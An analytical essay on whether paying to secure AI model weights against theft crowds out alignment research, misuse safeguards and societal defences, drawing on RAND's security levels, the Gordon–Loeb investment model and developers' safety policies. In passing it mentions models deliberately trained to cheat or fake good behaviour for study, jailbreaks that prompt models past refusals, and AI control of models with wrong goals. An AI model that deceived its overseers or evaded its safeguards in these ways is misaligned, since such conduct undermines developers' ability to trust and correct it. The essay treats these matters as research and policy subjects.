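# Whether AI weight security and other safety spending compete for the same budget

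## What is being paid for, and what it means for budgets to compete

Companies that build advanced AI models spend money, staff time and computing power on preventing thieves from copying those models. They also fund research into making models behave as intended, filters that keep users from getting dangerous help, and sometimes public protections such as screening orders of synthetic DNA. Governments and philanthropic foundations pay for parts of this work as well. When spending on theft protection rises, some of the other work may shrink, or it may continue unchanged because the extra money came from elsewhere. Which happens depends on who is paying and what they would otherwise have bought.

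### Model weights and the reasons to guard them

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". For the largest models, the file is terabytes in size. Weight security is everything a developer does to stop someone stealing the weights, including cyber defence, access control, staff vetting, secure hardware and guarded buildings.

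Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves. So a theft can give a competitor most of what the developer paid for.

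The public has a different reason to care about weight theft. While the developer holds the only copy of a model, it can refuse requests, watch for abuse or close accounts. It has no such control over stolen copies, and nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal, reputational or commercial pressure that legitimate companies do.

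As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, "and arguably two", citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of documented thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

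### The five security levels

RAND grades protection by the attacker it should defeat. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights held only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
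| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

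RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

Cost and effort rise steeply along the scale, and inconvenience makes up a growing share of the burden. By SL4, RAND expects security to reduce productivity and efficiency significantly more than at lower levels. At the top level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would place any system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights inside an enclave cut off from outside networks. Each enclave would occupy a single building, and large transfers out of it would travel on encrypted physical media. These requirements would complicate training one model across several sites, a problem the standard lists as an open question.

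Experts do not agree that all this is necessary. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

Companies do not announce which security level (SL) they have reached, so the available estimates are informed guesses. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. She talks to the companies because she co-leads a task force that is trying to make SL5 possible, but she offered the estimate as her own. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, assigns no level, but it notes that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient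 against sophisticated attackers.

The most recent assessment is Bearman (2026), *Closing the AI Security Gap*, posted on 21 May in *The Attack Surface*, a newsletter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Bearman judges leading developers "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and says some have adopted measures closer to SL4. He cites Anthropic, which allows only approved programs to run and limits the rate at which data can leave its network. He gives little evidence for the overall judgement, and he also describes an incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. SL3 is still the best working estimate. If it is about right, the spending now in question is mostly for going beyond SL3, where the measures are most expensive and interfere most with other work.

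### What extra security might displace

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. For example, researchers may deliberately train a model to cheat on its tasks or fake good behaviour (a "model organism") so that they can study how such faults arise and how to catch them.

Misuse safeguards are built into a deployed model or added around it to stop users from getting dangerous help. A familiar example is a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

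Societal defences are protections outside the AI company that limit harm whoever causes it. In DNA synthesis screening, for example, a supplier checks each order for dangerous genetic sequences before filling it. The screening works equally well against someone using a stolen model, a free model or a textbook.

Here, "other safety spending" means all of these together, though they relate to weight security in different ways. A theft can undo a misuse safeguard, so the value of spending on refusals depends partly on the weights not being stolen. Societal defences keep working after a theft, and strong ones make it less harmful.

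Google DeepMind has used that last point as a reason to spend less on security. Its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. For some capabilities it stops at SL2. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company reasons that automated cyber defence and "social adaptation" could soften the effects of a leak, so that higher security and "the resulting costs to innovation" are probably not warranted. The cost on the other side of that scale is slower innovation; the passage does not mention alignment research going short. (The blog AI Lab Watch saw no details or other reasons to think the company's security plans credible.)

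### Two views of where the money comes from

On what might be called the single-sum view, a developer will give up only so much money, speed or usefulness for safety, and every safety measure draws on that total. The clearest statement of the underlying idea is *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from Redwood Research, a group that works on AI risk. In its simplest case, employees who worry about safety bargain with their company. The company concedes changes "up to a fixed total cost to their objectives", and the employees choose which changes to ask for. If weight security is one of those changes, the more of the total it uses, the less is left for other safety measures.

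That last step is an inference. Redwood's post does not discuss weight security, is not based on budget data, and is largely about when the model fails.

On the property view, a company guards its weights for the same reason a bank guards its vault. It would pay for security even if it had no interest in safety, so the money was never available for alignment research or biosecurity. This view is harder to attribute to a named proponent, because it appears mostly as an assumption in arguments about something else. RAND remarks that there "has always been a commercial motivation" to secure AI models, while explaining why the public now has an interest too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for public investment in security that "individual companies cannot justify commercially", which implies that companies can justify the rest. Aschenbrenner complains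 that a security measure that slows a developer by 10% may hurt it against its rivals even when the country would gain. All three treat security as a business decision, but none sets out to show that the money could not have gone to other safety work.

Both views could be right about different parts of security spending. RAND's experts thought that many organisations, including ones that build no frontier models, already had much of the lower-level protection in place, so spending on it looks like an ordinary business expense. It is less ordinary for a company to isolate its most valuable product from the internet to protect it from a foreign intelligence service. If the company does this mainly for the public's sake, the spending looks much more like one of Redwood's concessions.

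### The crowding-out rate

Crowding out happens when spending on one thing causes less spending on another. The crowding-out rate, as used here, is the share of each extra dollar of weight security that would otherwise have gone to other safety spending:

crowding-out rate = fall in other safety spending ÷ rise in weight security spending

Suppose a developer adds $100 million to its yearly security budget. It gets $85 million by delaying product work, $10 million in new revenue from customers who sign up because of the better protection, and $5 million from its budget for misuse safeguards. The added security spending therefore displaces other safety spending at a rate of 5%. These figures are invented.

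In its pure form, the single-sum view predicts a rate near 100%, at least for a developer that has already spent up to its limit, while the property view predicts a rate near zero. Most of the practical disagreement is about where a given payer falls between these extremes. A payer's rate can also change as it spends more. For example, the first $100 million might come entirely from product work and the next $100 million might not.

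The rate has to be measured against what the payer would have done without the extra security, which is hard to observe. If the safeguards team was going to lose $5 million anyway, the true rate in the example is zero. If the team was due to grow by $20 million but its budget stayed flat because the money went to security, the rate is 20%, even though the accounts show no cut.

Some measures also count as both weight security and other safety spending. RAND's SL3 list includes monitoring for malicious queries and blocking them, which protects the weights and also stops users from getting dangerous help. An accountant could book an engineer who does this work under either heading, and the choice would change the measured rate even if the work stayed the same.

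The rate also doesn't determine whether a trade was worth making. Losing $5 million of safeguards might be worthwhile or a serious mistake, depending on what those safeguards and the new security would each have prevented.

### Three ways to compete

The simplest kind of competition is for one payer's money. When a developer, government department or foundation allocates a sum, each dollar it spends on weight security is unavailable for anything else. Economists call money fungible because its holder can move it from one use to another, but the holder's own rules can restrict this a good deal. For example, a department with a cyber defence appropriation may have no power to spend it on vaccines.

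Security and other safety work can also compete for inputs that money cannot quickly buy. For SL4, RAND calls for a security team with experience of state attackers. Thiergart warns that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that separating information as strictly as secret government programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much. A developer could fund SL4 in full and still have to wait for qualified staff. Computing power can also run short if chips in separate enclaves can no longer work on one training run. Management attention is scarce too, since the same few executives may have to settle disputes over access, hiring and release dates.

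Some of this would directly affect alignment researchers. The *SL5 Standard* lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, among the tasks to be done inside the isolated enclaves. Bearman wants stronger controls to start with models that companies use internally, and his inventory includes model organisms and models without safeguards, both of which safety researchers work with. Their experiments could take longer even if their budget stayed the same.

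Different payers' budgets can also compete, when one payer spends less because another spends more. A public good, such as disease surveillance, protects people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. If criminals attack a hospital with a stolen model, the developer's weak security harms patients who had no say in it. Developers bear only part of the harm their models might cause, which is one reason they may buy too little protection. A payer who expects someone else to pay for protection has a further reason to spend less.

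Thiergart suggests that governments might offer cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a given level of weight security. A company might respond by buying more security than it otherwise would have, or it might accept the subsidy for work it had already planned and spend the savings on a larger model. If it did the latter, the government would have less left for other defences, and the weights would be no safer than they would have been without the subsidy. Gekker and colleagues want joint public and private investment to pay for measures that no single organisation could afford, which would avoid this problem if the money went only to such measures. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market.

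## How much weight security a developer buys for commercial reasons

A developer that cared only about profit would still pay to guard its weights, up to a point. Economists have a standard method for finding that point, but outsiders don't know the inputs needed to calculate a figure for a real AI company. The method does show why a profit-seeking company may spend much less on security than the public would want.

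### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. They use four quantities:

- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no security.
- L is the loss to the company from a successful attack, scaled down by the chance that nobody attacks at all.
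- z is what the company spends on extra security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

If the company spends nothing, its expected loss is v × L. If it spends z, its expected loss falls to S(z, v) × L, but it is also z poorer. It should choose the z that makes the sum of the two as small as possible:

total cost = S(z, v)L + z

Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending on security always reduces a company's expected loss, but that each dollar reduces it less than the one before. The company should therefore keep spending until the next dollar would save only one dollar of expected loss. Security beyond that point still reduces the expected loss, but by less than it costs.

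They solved the problem for two families of formula, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1, and S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0. The constants α and β measure how much protection the money buys. In both families the best spending is always below vL/e (e ≈ 2.718), so a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. The best amount is often much lower. In the first family, for example, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss when β = 1.

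Under the formula v^(αz + 1), spending reduces the risk to extremely vulnerable information so little that the company should not spend anything on protecting it. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its businesses when so many people know about the sale that the news will probably leak anyway. A developer facing a top intelligence service might be in a similar position. If another $100 million would barely change the odds of theft, a company interested only in profit would not spend it.

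Other researchers have found exceptions to the 37% limit. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson began with cases in which a large enough budget removes the risk completely. He constructed formulas that meet all the original conditions but under which it is worth spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition about smoothness, the figure could approach 100%. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the limit holds whenever S, the risk that remains at a given level of spending, is "log-convex". This means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

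Weight security may not meet that condition. Closing nine of a network's ten exits might achieve little until the tenth is closed too, and then the last dollars would do the most good. So 37% is not a safe ceiling for an AI developer. The rule about when to stop spending is more useful because it doesn't depend on a particular formula.

The model also simplifies in ways that matter for AI, since it considers only one threat, one decision and a fixed loss. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) adds the arrival of new security technology, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adds attacks that come in bursts. More importantly, Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses. They assume a company that cares only about average results,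 but people facing a catastrophe will usually pay extra to avoid it. The model therefore suits a developer's private decision better than the public's, and it probably understates what the public should be willing to spend.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is certain to try to steal a developer's weights, that the attempt has a 20% chance of success if the developer adds no security, and that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion. If the developer spends z on added security, the chance of success becomes S = v/(az + 1), where v is the original 20% and a is 0.01 per $1 million.

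The next dollar saves exactly one dollar when avL/(az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives:

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

In millions of dollars, avL is 0.01 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 4. Its square root is 2, so the developer should spend $100 million.

Now suppose the theft would cost everyone, including the developer, a total of $20 billion. Then avL is 40 and the best amount to spend is about $532 million.

| Extra security spending | Chance of theft | Developer's expected loss plus spending | Everyone's expected loss plus spending |
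|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $400 million | $4,000 million |
| $100 million | 10% | $300 million | $2,100 million |
| $532 million | 3.2% | $596 million | $1,165 million |

The first $100 million is the commercial portion, which the developer would spend on weight security for profit alone. It comes on top of any security the developer already had, because Gordon and Loeb count only additions. Spending the other $432 million would prevent about $1,370 million of expected harm, but only $137 million of that saving would go to the developer, so it would lose nearly $300 million by acting in the public's interest. The developer would need another motive for the extra spending, such as concern for outsiders, or someone else would have to pay for it.

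The commercial portion of security spending grows more slowly than the loss from a theft. If that loss rises from $2 billion to $8 billion, the developer should increase this spending from $100 million to $300 million. If the loss is $500 million or less, it should add nothing.

Large fixed costs widen the gap. Gordon and Loeb assume there are none, but they note that a big enough fixed cost would lead a company to buy no extra security. In the example, buying $100 million of security leaves the developer $100 million better off. If it first needed a new building that cost more than that gain, it would buy none of the security. Society would still benefit if the building cost up to about $2.8 billion. This matters most at SL4 and SL5, where much of the cost comes from isolated facilities and special hardware that a company can't buy a little at a time.

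### What a theft would cost the developer

The size of the commercial portion depends mainly on L, the developer's own loss. Gordon and Loeb suggest measuring a loss by the profits the company would miss on present and future sales. By that measure, the cost of training a model matters because a thief avoids it, and can charge less or put the savings into a better model. The training cost is not itself the loss, because the developer has already spent the money and still has its copy of the weights after a theft.

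How much business a thief could take by selling a stolen model depends on how far the developer is ahead of its competitors. One more seller makes little difference if customers can already get a similar model from several other companies, but a developer with a large lead has much more to lose. If the thief is a foreign government that uses the model only for spying, the developer might not lose any sales.

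A theft can also damage customers' trust if they hear about it. RAND's interviewees believed that most top-level state attacks never become public, so a developer might expect to lose few customers if a state stole its weights.

A developer also has less commercial reason to guard a model after releasing a better one, because a copy of the old model is worth less to competitors. The danger to the public may last longer. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon when it was new, it can still do so after customers have moved on.

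Finally, a rival may be able to copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival trains its own model on the other model's outputs, which it can collect by opening ordinary accounts and sending many questions. Isolating the developer's servers more strictly does not help, because the weights never leave them. The developer has to look for distillation in its customers' queries instead.

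Distillation reduces the private value of weight security, because the developer would lose some of the same money even if no one stole the weights. If rivals in the example could take half of the $2 billion through distillation, theft would cost the developer only the other $1 billion, and the best amount to spend on weight security would drop from $100 million to about $41 million. The public value might fall too, since a distilled model is also outside the original developer's control.

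Anthropic's security standard for less capable models used to include a commitment to defend against distillation, which the company dropped in October 2024, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It reasoned that those models were not yet dangerous enough to need the defence, though distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. This reasoning was about danger to the public, and a company thinking only of its property might have wanted the protection anyway.

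### Why the market may buy too little

Several people who wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights also wrote an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They accept that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but give two reasons why these incentives will not produce enough security.

One reason a developer may underinvest in security is that most of the harm from an attack falls on other people. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. The developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to prevent the sabotage. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) argues more generally that underinvesting in security can be rational for a company when others bear part of the damage.

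The other reason is competition, because a developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not may fall behind them. Unlike harm to outsiders, this raises the price of security for the developer. Suppose that each dollar spent on security in the example also costs the developer a dollar by setting it back against its rivals. The developer's best level of spending again falls to about $41 million, because doubling the price has the same effect as halving the loss. A rule that made all its rivals buy the same protection would reduce this added cost, and the developer could then spend closer to $100 million for commercial reasons alone.

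Competition only has this effect if security slows a developer down or takes money that it needs elsewhere. Basic measures such as multifactor login probably don't cause a developer to lose its lead, but cutting the weights off from outside networks might.

### The case that companies already have reason enough

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), sets out the opposing case before replying to it. On this view, AI developers already have market and reputational reasons to protect their property and limit the harm their models could do. Several have published security frameworks that promise stronger protection as their models become more capable, and many have the money and technical skill to keep those promises without government help. Outside rules could make things worse, because strict standards might shut out small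 companies or slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no similar burden.

I think the commercial case for weight security is strongest for protection against ordinary criminals and commercial rivals, because the developer would bear the loss if they stole something it could otherwise sell. The case is weaker when the harm would fall on outsiders, since a company can have plenty of money and skill but no commercial reason to use them to prevent that harm.

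Mitch and colleagues reply that developers may see security as an expensive constraint that slows them down, and may cut corners if they believe their rivals are doing so. They cite former employees of leading AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security. They add that the published frameworks differ in when they call for more protection and which measures they include.

Most of the researchers' evidence comes from other industries. They reviewed American rules that require companies to protect sensitive data or dangerous sites, including rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records and payment cards. Several of these rules followed repeated failures that they attribute to underinvestment by competing companies.

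Power grid companies and the payment card industry both first wrote common standards without the government, because one careless member could harm the rest. The card industry still sets its own standard. On the grid, some companies did not fully follow the voluntary standards, and the industry body asked Congress for help. A 2005 law gave it the power to penalise them. Companies can sometimes organise their own protection, especially when they suffer from each other's failures. AI developers may have less incentive to do this, since a theft from one company could help its competitors.

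These cases can't show how often markets fail to provide enough security. Mitch and colleagues looked at industries that already had rules imposed on them, which left out any that managed well without rules. Some of the rules also exist to protect government secrets rather than to correct underinvestment.

Between January and March 2025, the researchers also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They asked which security measures AI companies found hardest and where government could help. The answers are more about practical obstacles than about how much companies would spend on security for commercial reasons. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

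Mitch and colleagues offer four policy options that would change a developer's incentives. Mandatory government standards would penalise weak security. A federal authorisation scheme would reward secure developers with government business, although a company could opt out if the requirements cost more than the contracts were worth. Industry certification would give each developer some assurance that its rivals were paying for security too. Under the fourth option, companies would regulate themselves while government shared intelligence and expertise. The researchers expect mandatory standards to achieve the most security but burden industry the most, and self-regulation to achieve the least security.

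### Where developers say their own effort stops

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is unusually explicit about what the company will not promise to do alone. In the original version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separated Anthropic's plans for itself, which hold regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps that division.

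Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry diverge close to SL4 on RAND's scale. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equivalent to SL4. It plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures (ASL is Anthropic's own scale and does not match RAND's) and apply them to more kinds of use. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. Its own plan includes ambitious security research and detailed monitoring of its internal work, but does not guarantee that it will reach SL4.

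Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If it stopped to improve its protections while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. But it promises that if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises that if all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their overall efforts.

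This was less of a reversal than it may appear. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post, an Anthropic employee notes that earlier versions of the policy already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy also records what Anthropic has promised, which can differ from what it spends. Anthropic might reach SL4 without having promised to, and it has an interest in avoiding promises that its rivals don't make. Still, the company says that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which suggests that profit alone doesn't justify all of them.

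IFP's essay gives a second-hand, undated account of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's security policies. IFP criticises DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It found no commitment from OpenAI to concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have changed its policy since, and either may have better security than it promises.

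### How far the property view holds at each level

At SL1 and SL2, the property view is largely right, because a company with valuable software would want most of the measures anyway. Very little of the money spent on them would otherwise have gone to alignment work or public defences.

Spending on SL3 is still mostly commercial, because criminal gangs and dishonest employees can do a developer serious financial damage. But safety concerns can affect when a company adds protection. Mitch and colleagues report that Google strengthened its security after finding that a Gemini model was approaching a dangerous level of skill at cyberattacks. They also report that Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could not rule out that a new model would help people develop biological weapons. Both companies might have bought the same security later for business reasons. If so,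 concern for the public made them buy it sooner, and only the cost of buying it early was not commercial.

In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop. It argued that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards through a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model past its refusals, than to obtain stolen weights. This argument addresses misuse rather than commercial loss, since an insider who sold the weights could hurt the company even if nobody used them to build a weapon. But the standard covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic may also guard against insiders for commercial reasons.

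A developer's interest in protecting its property explains only part of the spending at SL4. A developer with a large lead and high profits might pay for some protection against state-backed groups. It would gain much less from stopping a state that wanted the model for espionage or weapons, and the measures slow its own staff. Anthropic's refusal to promise SL4 unilaterally is consistent with this, though its stated reason is that acting alone might not make the world safer.

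The property view fails at SL5 because protecting a company's sales is not enough to justify the whole project. IFP argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and that a suitable data centre is unlikely to be built without government support. It estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A company might still pay for some SL5 research to prepare for future government contracts.

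These judgements are based on incentives and public statements rather than company accounts. They don't establish whether the money for security beyond what a developer would buy for commercial reasons comes out of other safety work or out of profits and product plans.

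## Whether a developer has a single safety budget

Weight security beyond the commercial portion costs a developer more than it earns. The difference comes out of alignment spending only if the developer treats the two as alternatives, which depends on why it takes safety measures at all. Redwood Research's post on the safety-usefulness model distinguishes developers that weigh all safety measures against a single limit from developers that respond to whoever is pressuring them. Applying the model to weight security is an inference that Redwood has not endorsed.

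### How the model works

Each safety measure reduces both risk and usefulness. Usefulness can mean several things, such as how fast the developer makes progress. In that case, a burdensome measure might be equivalent to slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20%. The developer's safety budget is the most usefulness it will give up, and it adopts the measures that remove the most risk per unit of usefulness lost until it reaches that limit.

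People who want more safety can invent measures that remove more risk for the same sacrifice. They can also persuade the developer to sacrifice more, perhaps to the point of not releasing a model whose risks it can't control.

The model fits two different kinds of developer. Redwood Research calls one the "rushed reasonable developer". It has the same values and beliefs as the person using the model, but has less time than it would like, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. It doesn't care which team a measure comes from. If isolating a network takes three weeks and removes more risk than three weeks of alignment testing, the developer isolates the network and does less testing. Security then crowds out alignment work, and anyone who shares the developer's beliefs should approve.

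The rushed developer's budget can grow, though. Redwood argues that a developer in a stronger position will spend more on safety, because further progress is worth less to it. This effect is weakened because advances spread to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. Weight security slows the spread through hacking, so it can protect the lead that gives a developer time for alignment work.

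Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead and there is a 20% chance that its closest rival steals the model and wipes out the lead. Its expected lead is 9.6 months. A security measure that delays the developer by one month and halves the chance of theft raises the expected lead to 9.9 months (90% of 11), which leaves slightly more time for alignment work. If the chance of theft had been only 10%, the same measure would have cut the expected lead from 10.8 months to about 10.5. Security can therefore save more time than it takes, but only when theft by a rival is fairly likely and the measure works well.

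### What a reluctant developer concedes

The other kind of developer cares much less about the risks than the people trying to influence it do. Redwood calls this case "limited political will". The clearest example is the bargain with worried employees described earlier. The employees have leverage because they can threaten to quit. Because they work there, they can also choose measures well and check that the company keeps its word. The company concedes a fixed total, which is larger if more of its valuable employees join in.

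Security that a company would buy for profit anyway uses up none of this total, and any further security uses up less than its price. In the worked example above, the $432 million of security beyond the commercial portion saves the developer $137 million, so the concession is about $295 million. If the employees' total is fixed and already used up, the added security displaces about $295 million of other safety measures, a crowding-out rate of about 68%.

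The rate also climbs as spending grows. In the notation of that example, with L as the developer's own loss, the share of the next dollar that has to come out of the concessions is:

1 − avL/(az + 1)²

This share is zero at $100 million, where the commercial portion ends, and 90% at $532 million, the best amount for everyone. Even a developer with a single safety budget can therefore add security just past the commercial portion while taking almost nothing from alignment work. The calculation assumes that the displaced measures bring in no profit. Alignment work that also makes a product more reliable would bring in some, so it too would use up less of the total than its price.

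### When outsiders choose the measures

Redwood Research thinks its model works poorly when a developer acts under pressure from people with different beliefs or priorities, and that these cases may matter more than the simple bargain. Under such pressure, the developer looks for the cheapest way to satisfy those people, which may not be the cheapest way to reduce risk.

Employees who haven't thought much about the risks may settle for measures that only sound good. Outside risk assessors have to persuade an audience, so they focus on what they can justify to it, and the company works on the same things. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, prefer ones outsiders can verify, and face lobbying over the details.

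A law that capped total risk would avoid much of this, since the developer could meet the cap in the cheapest way. Redwood doubts such a law would work. It expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% annual risk of AI takeover, which regulators would find intolerable if they believed it. A company that passed a risk test under those conditions would probably have relied on an inaccurate assessment.

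A developer that spends on safety because of outside pressure may have no general safety budget to divide. If a regulator drops its demand for isolated servers, the developer can use the time saved to release its next model sooner. It has no reason to spend that time on alignment testing unless someone else asks for the testing.

Weight security has an advantage here because it is easier to specify and audit than alignment. An inspector can check whether a company encrypts its weights, how many people can access them, and when it last reviewed that access. Nobody can yet inspect a model's goals in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve companies and found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research directions instead.

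The advantage has limits. An inspector who confirms that a security control exists may still not know whether it would stop a foreign intelligence service. Some work on misaligned models is also fairly easy to check. AI control, for example, tries to keep a model from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. Redwood says it has favoured this work partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than they can evaluate alignment.

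Outside pressure could therefore increase spending on weight security every year while alignment work stayed small. Cutting security would not help alignment in that case, even though security would appear to be crowding it out. The two might instead compete for outsiders' effort. Redwood suggests that where its model fails, people should rank measures partly by how much of their own effort it takes to get a company to adopt them. An advocacy group that spends a year on a security bill has less time for an alignment bill.

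### The same three measures under both regimes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is considering three measures. Their effects on risk simply add up.

| Measure | Delay | Risk removed | Risk removed per unit of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating the weights | 6 units | 18 points | 3 |
| Filtering dangerous requests | 4 units | 8 points | 2 |
| Alignment testing | 6 units | 9 points | 1.5 |

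If the developer accepts a fixed total of 10 units of delay, it isolates the weights and installs the filter. That removes 26 points of risk and leaves no room for alignment testing. If the developer couldn't isolate the weights, it would do the testing instead. So isolation adds 6 units of security work and displaces 6 units of alignment work.

Now suppose the developer has no such total. A regulator insists on isolating the weights, business customers insist on the filter, and nobody with power over the company asks for alignment testing. The developer adopts the same two measures and accepts the same 10 units of delay. But if the regulator withdraws its demand, the developer keeps the filter and uses the other 6 units to make faster progress.

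| Regime | Measures with isolation | Measures without isolation | Crowding-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of 10 units | Isolation, filter | Filter, alignment testing | 100% |
| Separate outside demands | Isolation, filter | Filter only | 0% |

An outsider who saw only the company's spending could not tell which regime applied, but the effect of cancelling isolation depends on it. The risk removed falls from 26 points to 17 under the fixed total, and to 8 under separate demands. Someone who cut security to make room for alignment would be making a poor trade in the first case and would get no alignment work in return in the second.

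Real companies probably mix the two. Suppose employees could get their company to run a shorter, 3-unit version of the alignment testing, but only if the regulator was not already slowing the company down. Isolation, which takes 6 units, would then displace 3 units of alignment work, a rate of 50%.

Separate demands can also add up to more than a developer would concede in one bargain. If employees had enough power to insist on the full alignment testing as well, the developer would accept 16 units of delay. Management might tell the employees that, after meeting the regulator's demands, it would accept no more delay, and the total would again be roughly fixed.

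### What the law requires

Laws on weight security seem to fit the separate-demands regime, though each leaves the developer some choice. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Companies can show compliance by following the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). The code is optional, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

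Companies that sign the code make separate commitments on "safety mitigations" and "security mitigations", so more alignment work does not excuse them from protecting their weights. The security commitment has detailed requirements, such as keeping a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypting those weights with at least 256-bit security, and reviewing who has access at least every six months. Signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. For safety mitigations, the code mostly gives examples, from filtering training data to techniques that offer "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", and asks signatories to choose appropriate ones.

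The code is more specific about testing. Signatories should give evaluation teams enough staff and computing power, and the code suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most systemic risks. Independent evaluators must usually take part. So the code protects some safety work from cuts, but a developer can more easily scale back research into fixing the faults those tests find.

Much of the security list, such as multifactor login and regular software updates, resembles the measures at the lower RAND levels, so requiring it displaces little other safety spending. Vetting staff and using hardware that shields the weights even while a model is running could cost more.

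Beyond this list, the code allows the kind of choice described in Redwood's model. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria that they write and justify themselves. If the risks are too high, they can add "safety and/or security mitigations". A developer worried about a model escaping its control might therefore choose between more alignment training and stronger isolation. The code also requires "appropriate" money, staff and computing power for managing risk, but sets no amounts or shares.

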